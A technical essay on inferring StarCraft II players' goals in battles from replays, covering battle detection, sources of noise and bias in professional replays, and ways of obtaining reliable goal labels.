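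Re-simulating SC2ReSet would provide many more professional battles. At the speed that Ferenczi and colleagues measured, its 17,895 replays would take about 27 hours on one 16-core computer. Recording every game loop from both sides would take longer, and because the replays span six years of tournaments, they would require many versions of the engine. If the games were as large as those in the Esports World Model Dataset, about 62 MB each, the set would take up 1.1 TB. Ferenczi and colleagues have already published a re-simulated set of tournament games, but it records the state only when a player acts.

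### Finding where a battle begins

A continuous record of a match doesn't mark where the battles are. The simplest way to find them is to look for deaths. Synnaeve and Bessière count a battle as starting when a unit dies with at least two military units nearby. They draw a boundary around the fight that accounts for the units' ranges, and record the units inside it. Each further death in the same fight updates the boundary and restarts a timer, and the battle ends when the timer runs out.

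This rule starts the record too late to show how players set up their kills. Uriarte and Ontañón give the example of a ranged unit that kites a melee unit and eventually kills it. A record that starts at the death leaves out the stepping back and firing that made the kill possible, so the kill looks effortless. The rule also misses any encounter in which everyone survives, including a successful escape.

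Lin and colleagues partly correct this by adding time around the deaths. They group deaths that are close together in space and time, drop groups of fewer than three, and extend each remaining battle by six seconds in both directions. The extra time captures some of the manoeuvring, but not a long chase before the first kill. A raid that kills only two workers doesn't count as a battle. The fixed margin could also leak information to a model that infers goals during the fight, because if every clip starts six seconds before a death, the model can learn that a unit is about to die.

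### Uriarte and Ontañón's method

Uriarte and Ontañón look for the threat of violence instead of its results. They developed the method for Brood War, to collect fights for their combat models. It works as follows:

1. Check every military unit that isn't already in a battle. A military unit is one that can deal damage with a weapon or spell, detect invisible units, or transport others.
2. Start a battle if one of these units is aggressive or exposed. A unit is aggressive if it has an order to attack or is inside a transport. It is exposed if it is within the attack range of an aggressive enemy.
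3. Find the participants. Take all the units within range of the unit that triggered the battle, then add all the units within range of any of those.
4. Follow the fight, noting when each unit dies. Mark units that never take part as passive, such as workers that carry on mining under attack.
5. End the battle when one of four things happens: one army is destroyed, no unit has attacked for 144 frames (six seconds), new units join in, or a player gives up the match.

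In symbols, if *u* is the unit that triggers the battle and inRange(*u*) is the set of units within its attack range, the participants are

*D* = ⋃ inRange(*u*′), taken over every *u*′ in inRange(*u*).

The method then divides *D* into the two players' armies. This works only if inRange includes units on both sides. If it included only enemies, the second step would lead from the enemies back to the first player's units, and the enemy army would be missing from *D*.

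The finished battle record contains the start and end times, the reason the battle ended, both armies at the start and at the end, the time of each death, and a list of passive units.

The exposed condition is especially useful for studying goals because it lets the method record a player who only wants to get away, as well as one who wants to fight. When the zealots charge, the marines become exposed as soon as they are within reach of an attack, even if they never fire.

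### How filtering removes the retreats

Uriarte and Ontañón applied the method to 600 replays, 100 for each pairing of races, and report 140,797 battles. That is about 235 per game, roughly ten times as many as Synnaeve and Bessière found, whose method records a battle only when a unit dies. The count is higher partly because Uriarte and Ontañón include encounters without deaths, and partly because they split a long battle whenever new units arrive.

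| How the battle ended | Battles |
|---|---|
| New units joined | 99,598 |
| No attacks for 144 frames | 40,820 |
| One army destroyed | 11,454 |
| A player gave up the match | 653 |
| Sum of the four endings | 152,525 |
| Total reported | 140,797 |

The four counts add up to 11,728 more than the reported total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the definition of a battle record allows only one ending per battle. Whichever total is right, around two-thirds of the battles ended because new units joined, and only about 8% ended with an army destroyed.

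Uriarte and Ontañón used only the battles in which one army was destroyed. They also excluded battles with mines, which can damage their owner's units, and battles in which one army never fought back. This left 6,066 battles, about 4% of the reported total. On average, these lasted seven seconds and involved 9.4 units.

The selection made sense for their purpose, which was to test predictions of who wins a fight and which units survive. For studying goals it would be badly biased, because a successful retreat leaves both armies alive. The three readings of the retreating marines show what would happen:

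- If the marines flee and the zealots give up the chase, the battle ends after six seconds without an attack, and the filter removes it.
- If the marines lure the zealots towards siege tanks that were out of range at the start, the tanks count as new units when they open fire. The record ends just as the trap begins to work, and the filter removes it.
- If the marines kite the zealots until all of them are dead, the filter keeps the battle.

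The filter would also keep failed escapes in which the marines fire a few shots and then die, but remove those in which they run without firing. In the remaining battles, players would step back mainly before they destroy the enemy or lose everything, so a model trained on these battles would have little chance to learn that players also step back to save their units.

The counts don't show how many of the 40,820 battles that ended quietly were retreats. Some were probably brief exchanges that neither player cared about. But almost any successful retreat would be either in this group or among the battles that ended when new units joined, and the filter removes both.

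### Adapting the method to StarCraft II

The general approach carries over to StarCraft II, but several details would have to change:

- Convert the times. Six seconds of peace is 144 frames in Brood War but about 134 game loops in StarCraft II.
- Take each unit's range from the game data for the version in which the match took place, and include spells and upgrades.
- Require an enemy nearby before calling a unit aggressive. Otherwise an army on an attack-move order could trigger a battle while crossing an empty part of the map.
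- Stop treating every unit inside a transport as aggressive, because players also use transports to rescue units.
- Note the arrival of new units and continue the same record. This keeps the lure and the ambush together.
- Keep every type of ending, and store it as information about the battle instead of using it as a filter.
- Include some time before the trigger and after the last shot. The time afterwards can show whether the marines reached the bunker or turned round to fight again. The length of the lead-in should vary, so that a model can't use it to predict when the fighting will start.
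- Find battles using both players' records, but give the model only one player's view. If tanks fire from inside the fog, the opponent's record alone may not show who is attacking.

The choice of six seconds also needs testing. If marines run for seven seconds before turning to fight beside their tanks, the method records a retreat and a separate ambush, although the player may have planned both as one manoeuvre. A longer limit would keep them together but also merge some unrelated skirmishes. Researchers could ask experienced players to mark the start and end of battles in a sample of matches, then choose the limit that best matches their marks.

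## What makes professional replays noisy or biased

A replay stores every command a player entered, including slips and habitual commands, and units also act without commands. The battles in a dataset are an unusual selection, and the players in them often misjudged what they were facing. All of this can lead a model to infer the wrong goals.

### Repeated clicks

Peters, Esfandiari and West report in *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II* that many actions in a replay are repeated clicks on the same part of the screen. They suggest that some players do this to keep up their tempo during a fight. Players also click rapidly in the first two minutes, before there is anything to fight. In interviews the paper cites, players described this as a warm-up.

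A model that treats every click as new evidence will become too confident. Suppose a command to move back is twice as likely if the marines are fleeing as if they are kiting, and the model starts with equal probabilities for the two. One click should raise the probability of fleeing to 67%. If the player clicks five times for a single decision and the model counts each click separately, the odds of fleeing become 2⁵ to 1, a probability of 97%.

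Repeats are easy to find because the same units receive the same command at nearly the same point on the map within a fraction of a second. A researcher can merge them into one action with a start time and a duration. Players use a similar measure, effective APM, which leaves out repeated and invalid commands. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute* notes that APM has no standard algorithm, so figures from different tools may not be comparable.

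Merging similar commands can also remove meaningful ones, since several move commands to slightly different points may steer a unit around an obstacle. Limiting clicking speed would be worse, because it would remove more commands from strong players, who tend to issue more of them. In a sample of 45,834 ladder replays, Peters and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between actions per minute (APM) and matchmaking rating.

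### Misclicks and lost orders

In 2019, Simon Dennis, a psychologist in Melbourne, asked players on the forum TL.net whether people could watch part of a replay and predict how the match would continue. One player warned that a single misclick can change the result of a battle.

Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes* (2026) describe cases in which units did not do what the player intended. Players who tried to attack a Stasis Ward, a Protoss trap, could easily send their units underneath it instead. Melee units ordered to attack a Terran worker could drop the order when the worker moved through the building it was constructing. A model might conclude that the first player wanted to walk into the trap and that the second no longer wanted to attack the worker.

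The best sign of a misclick is a quick correction, where the same units receive a different order before they have moved far. A lost order shows up as a change in a unit's current order without a new command. Neither test is perfect, since players also change their minds and don't notice every mistake.

A model can allow for slips by giving every action a small probability of being accidental:

P(*a* | *g*) = (1 − ε) P₀(*a* | *g*) + ε P_slip(*a*)

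Here P₀ is the probability that a player with goal *g* deliberately chooses action *a*, and ε is the share of actions that are slips. Without the second term, one action that makes no sense for a goal would rule that goal out for the rest of the battle. The rate of quick corrections gives a rough estimate of ε.

### Late reactions

A player may be fighting in two places while running an economy. van der Mijn and van Rijn (2021), in *Attention Does Not Affect the Speed of Subjective Time*, measured how these competing demands affect the timing of a routine task. A Zerg unit called a queen can inject a hatchery, the main Zerg building, to make it produce extra larvae 29 seconds later. The player should then inject it again as soon as possible. The researchers kept 13,456 games by 3,625 players who met their criteria, out of 28,354 replays.

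Players injected later when they had performed more actions in the preceding five seconds. After accounting for those five seconds, activity earlier in the 29-second window made no further difference. Delays also grew as a match went on and were shorter in higher leagues.

Injecting is useful for studying goals, even though it isn't combat, because practically every Zerg player wants the extra larvae. The goal stayed the same while the delay varied, so a late injection is poor evidence that the player cared less. Similarly, when marines stand under fire for two seconds, a model might infer that the player was willing to lose them when the player was actually busy placing a building.

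The camera's position and commands elsewhere in the previous few seconds can show whether the player was busy. A model can then give less weight to inaction during that time, or include a probability that the player hasn't noticed the fight. It shouldn't ignore inaction altogether, because a player who keeps looking away from a fight may have decided something else matters more.

The time a player needs to look and act depends on skill. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (Thompson, Blair and colleagues, 2013) analysed one StarCraft II game from each of 3,360 players at seven levels, from Bronze to professional. It divided play into cycles in which a player looks at one place, acts there and moves on. A cycle typically took about five seconds in Bronze and half as long among professionals, with a similar number of actions per cycle. Across all players, the first action came an average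 of 0.72 seconds after the player arrived at a new view.

In a seven-second fight, a Bronze player would have time for one or two cycles and a professional for about three. Two seconds of inaction is therefore weaker evidence of indifference from a Bronze player than from a professional. DeepMind also restricted AlphaStar's speed and view because of these limits.

### One order for many units

Suppose a player selects twenty marines, three of them badly wounded, and gives an attack-move order. A table of unit orders will show twenty marines attacking, and a model could infer that the player chose to sacrifice the three. The replay's command stream records only one command and the units it applied to, so a researcher should count it as one piece of evidence about the group. A separate command to pull out one wounded marine reveals more about what the player wants for that marine.

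The same command can also have different effects. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a program that learned from human replays, notes that actions with the same label work differently for different types of unit. In *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed*, Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019) explain that a right-click can mean move, attack or gather resources, depending on what the player clicks. The data should therefore include the target of each command and the types of unit that received it.

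### Units that act on their own

Units on an attack-move order choose their own targets. In the map-makers' forum thread *What value indicate how likely that the enemy units will attack*, one user describes hydralisks, ranged Zerg units, that were shooting at a group of workers but switched to a siege tank when it opened fire on them. An observer might infer that the player had decided to kill the tank.

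Other units do too little. According to *General Strategy*, Blizzard's guide to Brood War, units on a plain move order keep walking to their destination even when the enemy attacks them. If they walk into an ambush while the player is looking elsewhere, the player can appear willing to accept heavy losses to get there.

Checking the command stream helps in both cases. If no command named the tank, the hydralisks probably chose it automatically. The player may still have wanted to kill it, because a player whose units are already shooting at the right target has no reason to give another order. Researchers can run the same position in the game engine without new commands and see what the units do. If a command made the actual units behave differently, that is much better evidence of a goal.

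Patches change automatic behaviour too. In patch 5.0.16, Blizzard made High Templar and Ravagers, two ranged units, less likely to go after distant targets.

### Which games reach a dataset

Some replays are public because someone chose to share them. Białecki and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of their tournament dataset, SC2EGSet, depends on which organisers published their files. Robertson and Watson (2014) note that players also share their own games, and van der Mijn and van Rijn got all their replays from a site where individuals upload them.

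People probably share replays of victories and clever tricks more often than replays of routine defeats. This would make risky manoeuvres seem to work more often than they do, and a model could mistake a desperate player for a confident one. Blizzard's ladder matches players of similar skill, so a win rate far above half in an uploader's ladder replays suggests selective sharing. Using every game from a tournament, or replays that Blizzard collected automatically, reduces the problem.

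Even a complete tournament contains many games by the same few people, since winners go on to play more matches. Players also have personal habits, and identifying players from their recorded actions is a research topic in itself, as in *Identifying Players and Predicting Actions from RTS Game*. This and three other problems need simpler checks:

| Problem | How it arises | Possible wrong inference | How to detect it | What reduces it |
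|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same players recur | Winners play more matches | One finalist's habit is a sign of a particular goal | Count the battles per player | Limit each player's share, and test on other players |
| The same maps recur | Competitions use a small pool; patch 5.0.16 lists nine maps for two players | Any army near a certain ramp wants to hold it | See how well location alone predicts the goal | Use distances to bases, ramps and units instead of map coordinates |
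| A match appears twice | After a technical fault, organisers can resume a match from its replay | One fight counts as two independent examples | Look for files with identical early commands | Keep one copy of the shared part |
| Software plays or assists on the ladder | Some users break the rules | Inhuman speed is a sign of urgency | Look for extreme APM; Peters and colleagues found three players averaging 691 to 1,064 | Remove these games |

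### Patches

A patch can change which actions are sensible without changing what players want. Patch 5.0.16 cut the health of the Ghost, a Terran specialist, from 125 to 100 and raised its attack range from 6 to 7. Players might respond by keeping Ghosts further back. A model trained on games from both versions without version labels could infer that players had become more cautious.

The patch also reduced each player's starting workers from 12 to 8, which affects how large armies are at any given time. Blizzard then made further changes, listed in its *StarCraft II 5.0.16b Hotfix Patch Notes*, which PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026) covered in July. *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that by 1 October Blizzard was testing patch 5.0.17, which reverses most of the balance changes in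 5.0.16. The professional games in the Esports World Model Dataset date from 2025 and 2026, so a researcher should check whether they were played both before and after these changes.

Every replay includes its version number, which makes the problem easy to detect. The strictest remedy is to use only one version, but this can exclude many replays. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) started with over 300,000 replays from one version and kept about 18,000 after further restricting them to a single map, games with at least one Protoss player, a minimum rating and a minimum length. An alternative is to keep several versions and give the model each unit's actual health, range and speed, so that the input data reflects when a Ghost is weaker.

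### Battles that don't happen, or don't finish

Strong players avoid fights they expect to lose. One of the players who answered Dennis pointed out that the loser of a fight could often have pulled back and waited. Many of a professional's decisions about fighting therefore produce no battle in the data, even before filtering removes retreats. A model trained only on battles could learn to infer that both players want to fight whenever two armies meet.

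The fights that do happen are also more likely to involve a misjudgement. If both players could have left but stayed because they expected to come out ahead, usually at least one was wrong. The player who told Dennis that losers could often have pulled back also said that even the best Protoss players sometimes walk into big fights and lose because they overestimate what their micromanagement can achieve. A model that assumes players have good judgement might infer that such a loss was a deliberate sacrifice.

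To find out how often players avoid fights, a researcher can look for moments when two armies come within sight of each other and then separate. Adding these encounters to the dataset gives the model examples of players declining to fight. Estimating each player's chances from what that player could see can help distinguish a reasonable gamble from a sacrifice.

Matches also end early when players surrender. If a Terran player leaves with six marines still alive, the replay doesn't show whether the marines would have escaped, and the opponent may not have reached their goal. A model that takes the last recorded state as the outcome could wrongly infer that the opponent meant to spare the marines.

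The replay records when a player leaves, so battles cut short this way are easy to find. A researcher should mark them as unfinished, because the opponent had not killed the marines by then but might have done so later. Białecki and colleagues also warn that some games in their dataset may have ended early for unknown reasons, so a short game is not necessarily a surrender.

### Convention and purpose

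Professionals study one another's games and settle on strategies that work, which players call the metagame, or "meta". One player said that predicting the next minute of a professional game mostly means asking whether both players will follow the meta. This predictability makes forecasting easier, but it can make goals harder to identify.

Suppose professionals step their marines back from zealots in 95% of fights where they want to kill the zealots and 95% of fights where they only want to delay them. Stepping back is then no evidence for either goal. If professionals want to kill the zealots in nine out of ten fights in the training data, a model can still be right 90% of the time by always giving that answer, without learning to recognise the exceptions.

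Researchers can detect this by giving the model only the map, the time and the two armies. If it does almost as well as it does with the movements included, it is relying on convention. Researchers can reduce the problem by including more battles in which players depart from the usual approach. Patches may also help. When a patch makes a standard manoeuvre less effective, players who used it for a purpose have a reason to switch, while players who followed habit may keep using it for a time.

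Thompson, McColeman and colleagues found that experts' sequences of actions are generally more varied than those of weaker players. They sorted actions into seven broad types, such as selecting units, right-clicking and moving the screen, so they measured variety in how experts operate the controls. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that professional play is narrow, because those experts could still be following the same few battle plans.

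### Professionals or a mixture of players?

The main argument for using professional replays is that professionals make fewer blunders. Models that infer goals usually assume that people act to achieve them, and this assumption fits professionals better. Most of the players who advised Dennis recommended games from the top leagues, because weaker players make mistakes that are hard to predict. Thompson and colleagues also found signs that players in the lowest leagues avoid units and abilities that need careful aiming, so such a player might want to stop an enemy army but not use the best spell for it.

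Replays from players of varied skill provide a wider range of behaviour and far more data than professional replays alone. *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* (2021) recommends that datasets for predicting what players will build ideally cover varying levels of expertise. Varied skill can also help a model that infers goals in battle to separate what players want from what they are able to do.

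Comparing professionals only with beginners can mislead about which behaviors predict skill. When Thompson and colleagues compared Bronze players with professionals, the use of hotkeys to select units seemed a much better predictor than the speed of the first action in a new view. But speed was the better predictor in all four comparisons between players from Bronze to Masters. The professional sample also consists of 55 games from a single tournament series in 2011, while the other players sent in ladder games, so some of the differences could be due to the setting rather than skill.

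It is probably best to train the model on replays from a continuous range of skill levels, with each player's rating as an input. The model could then learn that a late retreat is weaker evidence of a Gold player's goals than of a professional's.

### Feints, decoys and bluffs

Players sometimes move units so that the opponent will see them. A Protoss player might send zealots to the front of a Terran base, wait for the marines to gather there, and then fly a transport to the undefended workers at the back. A model given only the zealots' movements could reasonably infer an attack on the front.

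An analyst with the full replay can look for a feint, in which one force approaches, stays out of range and leaves while another force moves elsewhere. An abandoned attack can look the same, but timing helps to tell them apart. For example, if a transport set out before a group of zealots turned back, the two movements probably belonged to one plan. The list of goals also has to include influencing where the opponent sends their army.

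Some units can deceive the opponent. Protoss sentries can create hallucinations, which are harmless copies of real units, and Zerg changelings disguise themselves as enemy soldiers. From patch 5.0.16 until the hotfix removed the feature, hallucinations automatically inherited the orders of the sentry that created them, so a hallucinated army marching on a base in a replay from that period may not have been a deliberate bluff.

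A model that has only the opponent's view should sometimes predict an attack when the player is feinting. If most armies that advance the same way do attack, a high probability of attack is correct until further evidence arrives. Researchers should record which battles involve deception so that they can distinguish these errors from avoidable ones.

### When the analyst sees too much

*Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) notes that players can watch a saved replay without the fog of war. In a study of StarCraft spectators that Kotaku quotes, Gifford Cheung and Jeff Huang use "information asymmetry" for situations in which either the player or the spectator knows something the other does not. This asymmetry makes matches exciting to watch, but it can also make sensible decisions look foolish.

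Suppose a Terran player with eight marines sees six zealots disappear into the fog. Twenty seconds later, two of them reappear. The marines could easily beat two zealots, but the player retreats. An analyst who sees the whole map knows the other four have gone home, and concludes that the player made a mistake or cared only about keeping the marines alive.

The player has to consider that the other four may be just out of sight. Two zealots cost 200 minerals and eight marines cost 400. Assume that the marines will kill both zealots without loss if there are only two, and will all die without killing any if there are six. If *p* is the player's probability that the other four are nearby, fighting is worthwhile on average only when

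200(1 − *p*) > 400*p*, or *p* < 1/3.

A player who thinks there is an even chance of an ambush should retreat, even if their goal is to destroy as much of the enemy army as possible while losing few of their own units. The analyst has in effect assumed that *p*, the probability of an ambush, is zero.

Researchers can find cases like this by comparing the two players' records, because the four zealots appear only in the Protoss player's record at that moment. To judge whether an action was sensible, a researcher should use what the acting player could see then or had seen earlier, leaving out anything they probably didn't notice. This is even harder for a model that takes the opponent's place, because it has to estimate what the Terran player believes as well as what they want.

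## Choosing the goals and finding the right answers

A model that infers goals needs a list of goals to choose from. To check its answers, researchers also need to know which goal the player had, which a replay doesn't record. They can try to infer it from the player's orders or from what happened later, ask people who know the game to judge it, or use fights where they set the goal themselves.

### Three levels of goal

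Suppose eight marines back away from a group of zealots towards a ramp. A researcher could ask a model about three levels of goal:

| Level | Question for the model | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next target or destination | Where will the marines go, or whom will they attack, in the next second or two? | The top of the ramp |
| Aim of the manoeuvre | What does the player want from this movement? | To delay the zealots |
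| Purpose in the match | How should the battle help the player win? | By giving a new base time to finish |

Each level needs its own list and score, and the levels require different evidence. The unfinished base may be far from the fight, so a model given only the fight is unlikely to infer the purpose.

At the middle level, a short list could contain these aims:

- **Destroy:** kill enemy units.
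- **Escape:** get the player's own units away alive.
- **Delay:** keep the enemy from reaching somewhere for a time.
- **Protect:** keep a particular unit, building or position safe.
- **Raid:** kill workers or stop them from mining.
- **Draw away:** make the enemy's army go somewhere, as in a lure or a feint.

The list should also include "something else", in case the player's real aim is missing.

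### How detailed the list should be

A more detailed list gives more useful answers. An opponent who knows that the marines are running to a bunker, rather than to a transport, can try to cut them off. Researchers can also turn detailed answers into general ones by adding probabilities:

P(escape) = P(escape to the bunker) + P(escape to the transport).

They can't do the reverse.

The main drawback of a longer list of goals is that each goal has fewer examples. With 1,000 labelled battles, six goals would average 167 battles each, but 30 goals would average only 33. Rare goals might have two or three. People also disagree more often about fine distinctions, and some of these can't be made until late in a battle. For example, if the bunker and the transport are in the same direction, the best a model can do is give them equal probability.

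A list of goals that is too general hides important differences. For example, a list with only "fight" and "retreat" would put marines that kite to kill in the same category as marines that kite to delay.

Aims can also overlap at any level of detail. When marines kill zealots to protect workers, both "destroy" and "protect" are correct. Probabilities that sum to 1 make sense only if exactly one answer is right. Researchers can ask for the player's main aim, or have the model give a separate probability for each aim.

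### Recorded orders

The Esports World Model Dataset shows how precise recorded orders can be. In the Protoss–Zerg encounter described earlier, about nine minutes into a professional game, the Protoss player ordered 28 units to attack towards a point on the map. The player issued the command at game loop 12,048 and did not target a specific enemy unit.

Nine game loops (0.4 seconds) later, the Protoss player's record lists two orders for one of these units, an Archon. The first is to attack a particular unit, and the second is to attack towards the commanded point, about 17 map units away. The Zerg player's record of the same Archon, which Ma and colleagues print beside it, lists no orders.

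The Archon probably chose the first target automatically, because a new command from the player would normally have replaced the old one. The label could therefore be either the destination the player chose or the target the Archon was about to attack. Both are exact, and neither appears in the opponent's record. A researcher could give a model only that record and check its predictions against the orders, without asking anyone to interpret the battle.

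These labels don't show why the Protoss player attacked. The player may have wanted to destroy the Zerg army, push it back, or keep it busy while something happened elsewhere. Later movements might not show the reason either. If the 28 units advance and then turn back, this could be a failed attack or a successful threat.

Some orders reveal more about a player's goal. A player who tells marines to shoot a worker when enemy soldiers are closer probably wants to raid. Researchers could write rules to label the goals behind such orders, but testing a model against those labels would only show whether it had learned the rules.

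### Labels from later events

Researchers often use what happened next in the replay as the right answer. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011) describes a program that infers which buildings a Brood War player plans to construct. The researchers trained and tested it on 8,806 replays of highly skilled players, and scored it by how many of the next buildings it could predict. When it combined all its predictions and an error of one building was allowed, it predicted almost four buildings ahead on average.

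This is a reasonable test for plans about what to build, because players usually control what they build. But it misses cases where a player changes the plan after scouting the opponent. In a battle, the result also depends on the enemy, who is trying to stop the player from achieving the goal.

The way a fight ends in Uriarte and Ontañón's battle records doesn't reliably show what the player's goal was. Suppose, for example, that we label a fight "escape" if the marines survive and "destroy" if they fight until one army is dead. If the player wants the marines to escape in 100 fights and they succeed in 60, a model that correctly recognised the goal every time would score only 60%. A model that predicted from speeds and distances whether the zealots would catch the marines could score close to 100% without inferring anything about the player.

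Hindsight can also affect the wording of a question. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025), which is about training models to reason over long videos, includes a multiple-choice question on the intentions of two professional players, Zest and Reynor. The options describe how the match unfolded, for example that Zest's early strategy surprised Reynor and led to a quick win. In its printed reasoning, one model identifies Reynor as the winner and then eliminates two of the four options, so knowing the result made the question about intentions easier.

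Researchers should therefore store the result of a battle separately from the player's goal. Later actions are better evidence of the goal than results, because the player chose them. If the marines get away and immediately board a transport, escape is more likely to have been the goal. But the player may have formed that goal only after the fight began to go badly.

### Judgements by people and language models

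Commentators explain professional matches as they happen, so their broadcasts contain many judgements about goals. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed commentary on ten professional StarCraft II games. Of 1,024 explanations, only 27 gave a reason for something a player had done, while 376 were about what could happen next or could have happened. The figure of 27 is probably an undercount, because some explanations classified as other types also gave reasons. For example, one commentator praised a manoeuvre by saying that the player "knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now", which the researchers classified as a judgement of quality.

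*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) sampled 300 remarks from the same games to study how people explain their inferences about goals. In 132 of them, a commentator predicted what a player was trying to achieve. One said a player was "going to snipe the warp prism", meaning kill a Protoss transport. Live predictions are valuable because the commentator doesn't yet know the result.

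Commentary also has weaknesses as a source of labels. Commentators usually see both players' units, so they may interpret a decision using information the player lacked. They also miss events. In one case, two commentators watching a fight at one player's base noticed only afterwards that the other player had lost a base.

Dodge and colleagues found 80% agreement between two researchers who classified a third of the explanations. In the study by Alshehri and colleagues, four researchers agreed about 75% of the time on a tenth of the data, which also included explanations of a puzzle game. These figures measure agreement on how to classify remarks, for instance as a prediction or a reason, and not how often two commentators would infer the same goal or how often they would be right.

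A better approach is to ask several experienced players to label the same battles independently. Each labeler should see only what the acting player could see, and the clip should stop before the result is clear. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) suggests a way to choose the stopping points. Its participants watched StarCraft games and picked out 228 moments when they thought a decision had occurred.

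Researchers should correct the agreement between annotators for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 80% of battles "destroy" and 20% "escape", and they agree on 80% of battles. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80%. If kappa is low, the researchers can merge the aims that annotators confuse or write clearer definitions. Some battles will remain ambiguous, and for these it is better to keep the spread of answers than to force a single label.

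The players know more than any annotator, but asking them is difficult. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experts thought aloud while playing Wargus, another strategy game, and answered a novice's questions. Talking through a fast StarCraft II fight would probably make someone play worse. Players could explain their decisions after the match instead, but by then they know how each fight ended.

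Language models can label far more battles than people can. *TacticCraft* (2025) uses them to classify the tactical style in replays of strong players. Each label assigns probabilities to predefined styles, a format that would also suit uncertain goals. If one model produces the answers and another is tested on them, a high score shows only that the two models agree. Researchers should first check the labels' accuracy by comparing a sample with labels from experienced players.

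### Agents with objectives set by the experimenter

With artificial agents, researchers can choose the objective instead of guessing it. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) built a StarCraft II combat task with a primary objective and optional secondary ones. The agent starts with a group of infantry and must destroy an enemy command centre at the other end of the map. Each of the three lanes leading there has an even chance of being blocked. Two siege tanks defend the command centre in half of the episodes.

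The secondary objectives are two guarded buildings at the sides of the map. Capturing one usually brings reinforcements. The most valuable is the Starport, which provides Banshees. These aircraft can fly over obstacles, and no enemy unit in the task can shoot them down. Capturing the Starport is therefore both a goal in the fight over it and a step towards destroying the command centre.

The researchers wrote an expert agent that follows the first of these rules that applies:

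1. If the centre lane is open and nothing defends the command centre, attack it.
2. If there are Banshees, attack the command centre with them alone.
3. If there is a Starport with weaker defenders, attack it.
4. If the path to the command centre is clear and its defenders are weaker, attack it.
5. If either side building has weaker defenders, attack that building.
6. Otherwise, do nothing.

They compared this expert with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and one that acted at random, running 1,000 episodes for each. The expert destroyed the command centre in 52% of episodes, the trained agent in 13% and the random agent in 4%.

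To infer the agents' tactics, Sequeira and colleagues grouped similar episodes, which produced four groups for the expert and four for the trained agent. They then searched for patterns such as "when *C* is true, the agent does *A*" or "the agent does *A* until *G* is true". If a pattern fits a share *p* of the agent's episodes and a smaller share *q* of the random agent's, its score is

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

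Patterns that fit both agents equally well score zero, so the method favours behaviour that is unlikely to be accidental.

The results matched the expert's rules well. In one group, the aircraft attacked the command centre until it was destroyed, which corresponds to rule 2. This pattern fitted all of the expert's episodes and almost none of the random agent's. In another group, the ground units often stood still for 200 steps, as they would under rule 6.

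This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than inferring an opponent's goal. The method had access to the agents' commands, and it searched for patterns across many complete episodes rather than inferring a goal during one fight. The researchers also used their knowledge of the expert's rules to help choose the features, and they compared the patterns with those rules by inspection, without calculating accuracy.

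The study also shows why an agent's reward isn't always a good label. The trained agent received a large reward for destroying the command centre, but ran out of time in 64% of episodes. In its largest group of episodes, it usually tried to capture a side building and then wandered around the middle of the map, so "destroy the command centre" would poorly describe what its units were doing. For the expert, the rule in use at each moment is a more informative label than the final objective, because the final objective never changes.

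### Two ways to win

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of StarCraft II maps on which an agent controls five marines and can win either by moving one of them to a beacon or by killing all the enemy marines. Doing either ends the episode, so the agent can't do both. A cliff divides each map, and two bridges connect the sides.

The nine versions combine three, five or eight enemies with three layouts. In one layout, the beacon and the enemies are both across the bridges. In the other two, either the enemies or the beacon starts on the agent's side. There is no fog of war, and the enemies stay still until provoked.

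The researchers trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms, running each version three times for 10 million steps per run. Most failures were timeouts, in which the agent achieved neither objective within five minutes of game time. Agents rarely won by combat, even when they had five marines against three. They reached the beacon more often when it started on their side.

These outcomes don't reliably show which goal an agent was pursuing. The reward encouraged every agent to pursue both objectives, with 25 points for reaching the beacon and 10 for killing the enemies, plus smaller rewards for progress towards each. In an early pilot, one agent repeatedly sent a single marine towards the upper right, wherever the beacon was, and won when the beacon happened to be in the way. In a later pilot, some agents fought, lost units and retreated along a fixed path, and won if the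 path crossed the beacon. Panda and colleagues consider the later pilot's results unreliable because the available actions revealed where enemies were, but the example still shows how an agent can seem to have chosen an objective that it reached by accident.

A small change would make Two-Bridge a good test of goal inference. Researchers could train some agents only to reach the beacon and others only to kill the enemies, then hide the assignment from the model. The difficulty would depend on the layout. An agent's first movements reveal little when both objectives are across the bridges, but if only one is, an agent that starts to cross is probably pursuing that one.

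The researchers would first have to check that each agent pursues its assigned goal. They could move the beacon and see whether the agents assigned to seek it change course. Agents that don't should not be in the test, since their movements contain no evidence of the assigned goal.

### Combining the sources

The best approach is probably to start with fights in which the researchers set the goal, then move towards professional play. After testing the model on artificial agents, they could ask skilled players to play on similar maps with secret instructions, such as delaying the enemy for 20 seconds, and pay them for succeeding. The final test would use professional battles that experienced players have labelled.

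| Source of answers | What a good result would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded orders in professional battles | The model can predict the next target or destination | Why the player chose it |
| Results of professional battles | The model can predict how a battle will end | Whether the player wanted that result |
| Artificial agents with assigned goals | The model can infer a known goal from movement | Whether the method works on people |
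| Skilled players with secret instructions | The model can infer a known goal from human play | Whether it works in real matches, where players choose their own goals |
| Independent judgements of professional battles | The model agrees with experienced players | Whether those players are right |

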